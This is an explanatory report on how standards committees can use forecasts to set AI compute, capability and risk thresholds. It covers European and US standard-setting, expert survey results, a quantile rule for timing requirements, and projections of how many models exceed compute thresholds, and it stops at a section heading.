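# Forecasts of AI Capability and Risk for Setting Thresholds in Technical Standards

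## Standards, thresholds and forecasts: what each one is

A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out requirements or test methods, so that others can check a product or organisation against them. A threshold is a value, fixed in advance by a rule-maker, above which extra assessment, safeguards or restrictions apply. Artificial intelligence (AI) has few finished standards so far, and governments, companies and standards bodies still disagree about which thresholds future ones should contain.

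Choosing a threshold is hard because a standard begun today will take effect several years from now, and developers release new models every few months. Any threshold a committee picks therefore rests on a forecast of the models that will exist when the standard takes effect, even if nobody writes the forecast down. The same is true of codes of practice and thresholds in legislation, which serve as substitutes until formal standards exist.

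### What a standard does, and who writes it

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung quote the US government's working definition of a standard from a 1998 federal circular. It covers rules and guidelines for products and production methods, as well as definitions of terms, test methods and sampling procedures. A standard need not contain any numbers. Its authority comes largely from the procedure used to develop it: open participation, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and consensus at the end.

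A joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does much of the international work on AI standards. The IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, also publishes AI standards. Europe recognises three standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. CEN and CENELEC took on the standards for the European Union's AI Act and in June 2021 set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance.

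The US and the EU develop laws and standards in a different order. In the US, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it, industry experts converge on good practice, a private body turns some of it into a standard, and a law may later refer to that standard. The EU legislates first, in general terms, and then asks the standards bodies for the technical detail. If the European Commission approves the resulting standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, explains that a company that follows the standard counts as compliant, and the authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise. Companies can ignore the standard and interpret the law for themselves, but a threshold in a harmonised standard would still have close to the force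 of law.

European bodies prefer to reuse international standards where they can. For quality management, however, the Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, did not match those in the AI Act.

### From request to publication

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, revised up to July 2025) describes six steps in the European standard-setting process. First, the Commission sends the standards bodies a request that names the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date. The bodies usually accept, even when they doubt the date. Volunteer experts then draft the text, under confidentiality rules, until they reach consensus. In the third step, the enquiry, national standards bodies vote and comment on the complete draft. A hostile response can force a rewrite and a second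 enquiry. The fourth step is a formal vote and the fifth is publication. Finally, the Commission assesses the standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Working groups sometimes settle a dispute by leaving out the disputed material, which could easily happen to a numerical threshold on which countries disagree.

The first AI Act standard to complete the route is EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. JTC 21 began work two years before the Commission's formal request of 22 May 2023, but missed the request's deadline of 30 April 2025. The draft went out for national comment in autumn 2025, as Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes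 the emergency measures that the two parent bodies took that October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, while any comments would wait for the next version. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October.

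That makes just under three years and five months from request to legal effect, and more than five years from the committee's first meeting. This is fast for Europe, where the average standard takes six years. The Commission wants to cut that to four, The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Its proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine, includes clearer deadlines and more use of interim outputs and outside specifications. Even at four years, a committee that begins in January 2027 would not publish until January 2031.

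### The position in December 2026

EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Providers who apply it will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). It deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). These subjects go out of date more slowly than any statement of what models can do.

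The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the recitals give the late arrival of the harmonised standards meant to support the Act as one reason. The legislators did not tie the new dates to the standards' publication, so further delays to the standards will not automatically postpone the duties again.

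Standards for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, are further behind. Article 40 of the AI Act allows harmonised standards for these models as well as for high-risk systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the Commission chose to try out its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. In line with that choice, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026, a report on how to interpret the Code's provisions on responsibility for risk within a company.

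For the most capable models, the Code serves as a standard, and it includes a duty on providers to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. The Code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity. But the underlying legal duties are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who breach them.

The closed drafting process has itself become a subject of dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and for the minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission answered that the responsible department did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development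 of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters for thresholds because, when a confidential working group sets a number, outsiders cannot see which assumption about future models it rests on or tell when that assumption has failed.

Recent US activity consists of guidance and measurement. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme that grades models on data it keeps private, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). NIST's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre and two security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Most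 recently, on 24 November 2026, the centre asked for public comment on a draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have access to a model. The draft matters more for thresholds than the earlier work because several proposed thresholds depend on measuring uplift. It is an early step on the American route from good practice to standard.

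### Four kinds of threshold

In a mature field, experts can often set a numerical limit. Pouget and colleagues give the example of food safety, where a standard may set a maximum lead content in parts per million that a laboratory can check. They doubt that the standards for high-risk AI will include similar limits, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable products. They expect the standards to describe processes that call for expert judgement. Explicit thresholds for AI have appeared instead in legislation, codes and company policies, and they come in four kinds.

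A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations; the EU's figure is 10^25. Compute is easy to measure, and more of it has generally meant a more capable model, but the link is loose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less compute than people had believed necessary, and recommends using compute thresholds at most as a first filter.

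A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, usually as shown by a test. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is a system that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds were the most common kind in company safety frameworks when the brief appeared, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used them. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) include adequate safeguards in the definition, but acknowledge that other people mean the capability alone and treat safeguards as the response. The narrower meaning suits a standard better because a test can determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

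A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have failure data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have less data on failures and a weaker understanding of how their systems fail. Of the four kinds of threshold, this one is the most directly tied to what the public cares about, and it is also the hardest to apply.

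A red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Western and Chinese scientists, proposed several red lines, including a ban on any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A red line has a single level by definition. The other kinds of threshold can form risk tiers, which are ordered levels with stricter safeguards at each step.

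### What 166 experts wanted

Schuett and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of specialist opinion on these questions, a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and Oxford University. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024 they invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

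Agreement was strongest on the qualities of a good threshold. Outsiders should be able to verify it (1.56), it should be future-proof (1.47), governments should be able to enforce it (1.46), and it should account for uncertainty (1.38). Schuett and colleagues concede that "future-proof" can mean either robust to technical change or frequently updated, and they adopted the second meaning. On that reading, the experts were asking for a threshold that somebody revises, though some may have had in mind a number that lasts.

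Respondents also wanted thresholds to have a justification (1.42). They could not settle on what it should be, as the last column below shows.

| Threshold | Should exist | A role for it | Possible grounds for setting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.28 | Pick out models for further scrutiny (0.68) | Scaling laws, which relate compute and data to performance (0.31) |
| Capability | 1.13 | Show when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) | Threat models (1.05); uplift studies (0.61); risk thresholds (0.54) |
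| Risk | 1.07 | Inform decisions on release (1.22) | Expert opinion (0.63); other industries' thresholds (0.61); cost-benefit analysis (0.59); risks people accept in daily life (−0.02) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Trigger the withdrawal of a released system (1.07) | No statement in the survey |

Respondents clearly supported only threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm, as a basis for setting thresholds. They rated three quite different methods for setting risk thresholds about equally, so a committee can't use the survey to choose among them. Respondents were neutral overall on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block release (0.00), mainly because they distrusted current methods of estimating risk. There was only mild support for making thresholds numerical (0.62), and 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest such share for any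 statement.

Responses also differed by employer, which the overall averages don't show. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Respondents as a whole rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and saw conflicts of interest as a serious danger (1.54).

The results deserve moderate weight because nearly half of the respondents who gave a country were in the US or the UK, and the questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were the right tool. In a parallel public consultation, 14 of 45 participants raised the concern that compute thresholds can quickly go out of date. This is a forecast, so a committee could put a probability on it.

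### What counts as a forecast

A forecast consists of an outcome, a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding afterwards what happened. Forecasters write the rule before anyone knows the outcome, and they call applying it resolution. A forecast may also give a distribution instead of a single probability, for example a 10% chance that an event happens before 2028 and a 50% chance that it happens before 2031. Those dates are quantiles of the distribution, the 10th percentile and the median.

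The history of JTC 21 shows how a forecast differs from a target or a scenario. The delivery date of 30 April 2025 was a target. It was when the Commission wanted the standards, with no estimate of how likely they were to be ready. A scenario would describe what might follow if, for example, the standards arrived after the legal duties started to apply. Companies might have to interpret the law unaided, and there might be pressure to postpone it. This helps with planning but doesn't estimate how likely the delay is. The committee's chair came closer to forecasting in August 2024, when he told the media to expect the standards by the end of 2025. He gave an outcome and a date but no probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was.

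In May 2025, a forecast on the same subject could have given a 35% probability (a figure invented for illustration) that at least one standard would confer a presumption of conformity under the AI Act by 30 September 2026, as shown in the Official Journal. That forecast resolves as "no" because EN 18286 took effect two weeks too late. If the forecast had been about whether CEN-CENELEC would adopt a standard by that date, it would have resolved as "yes" eleven weeks before the deadline. A forecaster who wrote only that the first standard would be "ready" could have claimed success either way.

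A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another occurs. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that a novice could carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, given that the model scores above 80% on a particular test. If the condition is never met, the forecaster withdraws the forecast without scoring it. Most capability thresholds contain a claim of this form. A committee that requires extra safeguards above 80% is claiming that, for models nobody has built yet, serious harm becomes likely enough at that score to justify the safeguards.

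## Which decisions a standards committee faces, and what forecast each one needs

A committee that puts a threshold into a standard must decide what quantity to limit, what value to set, which test to use, when the limit takes effect, and when to review it. Each decision depends on a different forecast. The last column of the table gives examples of forecasts that should change the committee's choice.

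| Decision | Forecast that could change it | An answer that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity to threshold | Whether training compute will still track dangerous capability when the standard applies; who will have the capability | A good chance that models below the compute limit will have the capability: use a capability threshold |
| At what value | How many models will exceed each candidate value; how likely serious harm is at that value | More models above the value than the authority can examine: raise it or add a tier. Serious harm likely below it: lower it |
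| With which test | When the best models will saturate the test, scoring so high that it no longer tells them apart | Saturation likely before the standard takes effect: choose a harder test |
| From what date | The crossing date, including its early quantiles | A 10% chance of a crossing before the requirement can apply: act sooner by another route |
| When to review | How soon progress could use up the safety margin, the gap between the threshold and the level at which harm is expected | Likely before the next planned revision: bring the review forward |

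### Quantity, value, test and review

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises such thresholds for regulating developers without addressing who else may obtain the capability. The criticism matters most if dangerous capabilities spread mainly through small or copied models, because a limit on large training runs would then miss much of the problem. A committee therefore needs a forecast of who will have access to these capabilities before it decides to base a threshold on compute.

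A committee could also set a limit relative to the best current systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A committee that adopts this definition has to forecast how many developers will be within a year of the leader, rather than how capable models will be in 2030. It also has to estimate the chance that a specialised model with poor general scores will be dangerous, which the proposal acknowledges could happen.

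When choosing a threshold's value, a committee may be unable to say where serious harm begins. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this with two kinds of level. At a "critical capability level", a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The lower "tracked" levels, new in the April 2026 edition, concern significant harm. Using two tiers makes it less important to get any single value right, but the committee then needs a forecast for each tier.

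Tests differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three approaches:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. It is cheap, and it works only while the benchmarks still separate good models from better ones.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill that experts believe stands between novices and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. A committee that relies on it is forecasting that the same skill will still be the obstacle when the standard applies.
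- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of a harmful task, with and without the model. It gives the most direct evidence but takes the most time and expertise, so the forecast that matters is whether assessors can finish before release.

In biology, a committee may have few tests left to choose from. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found no test that the field accepts, that covers the whole path to an attack and that models have not saturated. Models have saturated the long-form questions on biological threats. The best models score about 52% on VCT, a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, but the test covers only one stage of the path. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole path, but nobody outside the company can repeat them. A committee that needs a biology threshold now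 would have to choose which of these defects to accept.

How often a committee can revise a standard affects how far ahead it has to forecast. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a US-led standards body that would update its evaluations every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. A European standard takes years to write, so it can't be updated quarterly unless the committee keeps the parts likely to change outside the main text. Millner and Heyen (2017) built a model to study whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when a decision-maker can adjust as information arrives. A committee has that option only if it can adjust, so slow procedures make long-range forecasts more important.

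### When a forecast is worth having

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, match the weather that occurs, or benefit someone making a decision. A standards committee seeks forecasts to help it make decisions. Many accurate forecasts would not help, because a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the committee decides and a plausible result would change the decision.

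Researchers have a way to measure part of this. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, scored questions by how much their answers would reduce uncertainty about a larger question. Let p be the current probability of the larger event and q the probability that the smaller question resolves as "yes". Let p1 and p0 be the probabilities of the larger event after a "yes" and a "no". The value of the smaller question is then

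H(p) − q·H(p1) − (1 − q)·H(p0),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty.

A committee shouldn't rank its questions by this number alone. Suppose it will issue emergency guidance whenever the probability that a threshold will be crossed before publication exceeds 10%. For its cyber threshold, the estimate is 60%, and a proposed study would move it to 90% or 30% with equal probability. The study is worth 0.30 bits, but the committee would issue the guidance either way. For its biology threshold, the estimate is 15%, and a study would move it to 25% or 5% with equal probability. That study is worth only 0.06 bits, but the committee should fund it because, if the estimate fell to 5%, the committee would not need to issue guidance. Before commissioning any forecast, a committee can write down what it would do after each plausible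 answer.

The entropy measure remains a good filter for badly written questions. Dai and colleagues contrast "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?", which nobody could settle, with a question on whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract within six months. They gave unresolvable questions a score of zero. Across 293 forecasting topics, the strongest of the eight language models they tested, all from early 2026 or before, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. They measured belief through prices on a prediction market, so the result may not carry over to technical questions. Still, it gives a committee little reason to let a model choose its questions.

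The committee needs the probability before it decides, but the outcome can come years later. A forecast made in 2027 about models in 2030 can shape a draft written in 2027. On the European route, the practical deadline is the enquiry, because changing a number after that point may force a second enquiry. If a question resolves before the enquiry, the committee can use the answer as well as the forecast.

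### The date: a rule for choosing it

A committee can derive a rule for only one of the five decisions, the date on which the requirement takes effect. Let d be that date and X the crossing date, on which the first model passes the threshold, both in months from now. If X comes before d, developers run models above the threshold without the required safeguards for d − X months. If X comes after d, developers and authorities spend X − d months complying with a requirement that no model yet needs. Let c_L be the loss from each month the requirement is late, and c_E the loss from each month it is early.

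Now suppose the committee postpones d by one month. If a model has already crossed, the postponement adds c_L. If none has, it saves c_E. The expected change in cost is therefore

c_L · P(X before d) − c_E · P(X after d).

Postponing pays as long as this is negative. Expected cost is lowest where it reaches zero, and since the two probabilities add up to one, that is where

P(X before d) = c_E / (c_E + c_L).

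The best date is thus a quantile of the forecast for X, and which quantile depends on how many times worse a month late is than a month early. If the two are equally bad, d belongs at the median. If a month late is three times as bad, d moves to the 25th percentile, and if it is nine times as bad, to the 10th, because 1/(1 + 9) is 0.1. This rule is a special case of a result in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), which covers any penalty for error that rises in a straight line on both sides of the outcome, at different rates. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) extends the result to a wider family of penalties.

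A committee needs more than a published median to set a date. Two groups of forecasters could both give a median of 24 months, one with a 10th percentile of 20 months and the other with 11. If the committee considers being a month late nine times as bad as being a month early, it should set its date at the 10th percentile, which differs by nine months between the two forecasts.

A committee should also name the quantile it wants, for example by asking, "By what date do you put the probability of a crossing at 10%?" Forecasters who are told only to give their best prediction may report a mean, a median or something else, and the reader cannot tell which. Gneiting simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One knew the process that generated the price and gave its true mean each day. Another gave the same very low number every day but had a slightly lower average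 absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because the median minimizes expected absolute error.

### An example in which the standard comes too late

In this invented example, forecasters give a median crossing date of 24 months from now and a 10th percentile of 11 months. The committee considers being a month late nine times as bad as being a month early, so d should be the 10th percentile, month 11. But its lead time, the time it needs to write the requirement and have the safeguards in place, is 30 months, so the earliest date it can manage is month 30.

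We can estimate the resulting loss by assuming that the forecast follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long tail of late dates, fitted to the two figures. The last column gives this loss as a multiple of the loss from being one month early.

| Requirement takes effect | Chance that a model has already crossed | Expected months late | Expected months early | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
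| Month 11 (10th percentile) | 10% | 0.25 | 18.1 | 20 |
| Month 24 (median) | 50% | 4.2 | 9.0 | 47 |
| Month 30 (earliest possible) | 64% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 75 |

Publishing the standard when it is ready is almost four times as bad as publishing on the best date. It would be the right choice only for a committee that considered publishing a month early about 1.8 times as bad as publishing a month late, and this committee considers late publication worse.

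The committee has to shorten the 30 months or start part of the work before the standard exists. Suppose writing and approval take 20 months and installing safeguards takes the other ten. If developers prepare the safeguards while the committee drafts, the requirement can apply in month 20, though there is still a 38% chance of a crossing before then. Google DeepMind already works partly in this way, and describes applying safeguards before models reach its critical levels as part of its normal development (Google DeepMind, 2025).

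An interim document shortens the writing time. If the committee can issue a short specification within ten months, and developers prepare the safeguards in parallel, the requirement applies in month 10, just before the 10th percentile of the forecast. However, the specification would have less consensus behind it and, in Europe, would carry no presumption of conformity.

The committee can set a lower threshold at a capability level it expects models to pass at least ten months before the dangerous one, and require developers to start installing safeguards there. Google DeepMind's similar "alert thresholds" sit slightly below each critical level and are meant to show that a model may reach that level before the next scheduled assessment. A lower threshold would not shorten the 20 months of writing, so the committee would have to place it in an interim document or in a code that already applies.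 The committee would also need to forecast the chance that models will go from the lower level to the dangerous one in under ten months, which depends on measured growth rates.

The full standard can still be worth writing if the committee aims it at the next tier up, a level that AI has less than a 10% chance of reaching by month 30, according to the forecast.

A standards committee needs forecasts because signs that a model is nearing a threshold may appear only shortly before it crosses. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. That is enough time to activate an existing safeguard, but not for a standards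 body to draft a requirement.

### Where the rule stops working

Committee members will disagree about how to weigh being early against being late. Being early costs developers money, some of which can be measured. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% in compute. Being late harms the public, and the harm may include events that have never happened. The committee can still test whether the disagreement affects its decision. In the example above, members who put the ratio anywhere between four and nineteen would choose dates between month 9 and month 14. All of them would reject month 30, so they could agree on an interim document without agreeing on the ratio.

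Harm may also grow unevenly with delay. If most of the damage comes after many people have gained access, a long delay does disproportionately more harm than a short one. The committee then needs the whole forecast distribution, because the likely length of a delay matters as well as its probability. At the other extreme, a single attack might become possible as soon as an unprotected model exists, so that a delay of any length brings the same loss K. In that case the requirement should start when the monthly probability of a crossing, given that none has happened yet, rises to c_E/K, and the committee should ask forecasters for month-by-month probabilities.

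The rule also treats the crossing date as independent of the committee's choice, but an announced requirement might lead developers to hold back a model or to finish it before the deadline.

### Writing the question

A forecast can inform a threshold only if both use the same metric, and company thresholds with the same label often use different ones. OpenAI's "High" cyber level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google's cyber level depends on the additional harm that would result. As Anterola and colleagues note, one model could meet OpenAI's definition without reaching Google's, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. A forecast about one company's threshold would therefore mislead a committee that had adopted another company's wording.

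People outside the company must also be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies often rely on private tests, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April edition, criticises the framework's dependence on internal judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing. Forecasters who expected a crossing that year and those who did not could both claim to have been right. It is safer to ask separately when a company first treats a model as having crossed the threshold and when a named test shows that it has.

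A forecasting question can be worded precisely and still be impossible to settle. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes many company commitments as too vague to forecast, such as Anthropic's aim of making non-state attackers "unlikely" to steal a model, with no probability attached. It also restates OpenAI's then-current "critical" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of the threshold's conditions is that an expert with the model develops a new and highly dangerous agent, while a matched expert without it fails in the same period. The condition is clear, but nobody could safely run that comparison and publish the result, so a committee would need a harmless substitute task.

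The forecast question should state the elicitation effort, meaning how hard testers try to bring out everything a model can do, because the same model can fall below a threshold in a quick test and above it in a thorough one. Google DeepMind tests models with supporting software and extra computing power, and warns that others may try harder than its own assessors. The question has to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and the standard has to use the same ones.

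Finally, the question must specify policy conditions. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Forecasters need to know whether an unreleased model counts and what happens to the forecast if a government orders a pause. The wording of the threshold can also change. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so a question about "the Critical threshold" must name the edition.

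### A vague threshold rewritten

Google's framework has a critical level for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches it when its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", as quoted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The quoted wording does not define progress, the historical rate or "substantially".

Anterola and colleagues propose a definition under which a model must make AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They consider it compatible with the thresholds of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To apply it, an assessor measures progress with benchmark scores, establishes the earlier trend, and checks whether a model has broken that trend. The fivefold figure comes from what the companies have already accepted rather than from an estimate of harm, so a committee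 that adopts it also adopts the companies' view of how much acceleration is too much.

On that basis, a committee starting work in January 2027 could put this question to forecasters, with "Index A" standing for a public index of benchmark scores that it would name:

> When will the best published score on Index A first rise, over three consecutive months, at least five times as fast as it did on average from January 2024 to December 2026? By what dates do you put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%?

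The accompanying rules would settle the remaining points:

- The organisation that maintains Index A runs every test, with the tools and computing budget it published in January 2027.
- An unreleased model counts from the day the maintainer publishes its score.
- If a government or an agreement among leading developers halts frontier training for three months or more before the event, the committee withdraws the forecast without scoring it.
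- If the maintainer discontinues the index, a named panel chooses a replacement and publishes its reasons.

If Index A had been gaining one point a month, the event would be a gain of 15 points in three months. The baseline period is fixed because a moving one would include any acceleration, making the threshold steadily harder to cross. The committee can use the forecast's 10th percentile directly in the timing rule.

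The question doesn't fully capture Google's meaning because it measures the speed of progress, whatever the cause. A sudden increase in spending on compute could produce a "yes" even if AI systems had contributed nothing to the research. The question could also resolve late, because a company that uses a model to speed up its own research would see the effect before any score was public. Google DeepMind intends to use such internal information when it assesses this level. A committee that wants the earlier date would have to require companies to report this information.

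## Forecasting how many models a compute threshold will cover

The number of models above a compute threshold determines how many an authority has to supervise. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its presumption of systemic risk rests on this. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still puts the threshold at 10^25 operations. The Commission has to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the figure.

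The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models with high impact capabilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power extends to ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations.

In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule from January 2025 that the government has since abandoned, used the same number. In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds.

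### Dividing up the total compute

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate how much computing AI developers will do in total and then divide it among models of different sizes. Their historical data come from a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The method has five steps:

1. **Total compute.** Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A 2024 analysis by Dean expects compute for all AI work to grow only 3.4-fold a year, as chips become more numerous and efficient and AI takes a larger share of them. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, which they admit is subjective, and arrive at about 4.1-fold.
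2. **The share spent on training.** They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. **The largest run.** They draw its share of each year's training compute at random, from a range of roughly 5% to 50%. At 50%, at most two developers could train a model of that size, while at 5% there could be twenty.
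4. **The spread across models.** In past years, each tenfold step down in model size received roughly a tenth as much compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, took about 90% of the compute, and the next band down took 8.6%.
5. **The simulation.** A program fills each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. It does this 1,000 times.

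The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Each year adds more models above 10^25 than the year before, although the percentage growth slows. In the table's simulation, 23 models are above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 are above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 are above 10^27 at the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold every two years would therefore keep the count roughly steady.

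Kumar and Manning also ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they had chosen the model's settings using data from those years.

### Starting from the largest run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of the largest training run, then works down to smaller ones. It calculates the largest run's size by multiplying investment in hardware, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment roughly triples each year until a single cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, and runs lengthen from an initial 100 days. The result continues the historical trend of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year.

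Epoch AI then places the other models relative to the largest, using the distribution seen since 2010, in which a few models are near the top and many are far below. It adjusts this distribution to match a forecast of how many models will come within a factor of ten of the largest, which reaches 11 a year in 2030. Finally, it projects the total number of notable models, which grows 18% a year to 162 in 2030. It draws that many models from the distribution and counts those above each threshold.

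Epoch AI's median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment stalls at $30 billion, and 528 in an aggressive one, where the largest cluster costs $1 trillion. Epoch AI gives no numerical probabilities for the scenarios, so a committee can't treat 61 to 528 as an interval like Kumar and Manning's.

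At first, the forecast depends mostly on the number of models that use nearly as much training compute as the largest run, because only those can exceed 10^26 FLOP. By 2030, a run of that size would be average, so the total number of models and the spread of their training compute matter more. Using spreads from two very different years, 2010 and 2017, can change the number of models above the threshold by up to a factor of two.

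Epoch AI tested a simplified version of the method on past data. Across four thresholds, its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models when they used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. The test extrapolated compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, so it does not show how well the investment forecasts work.

### Why the forecasts differ

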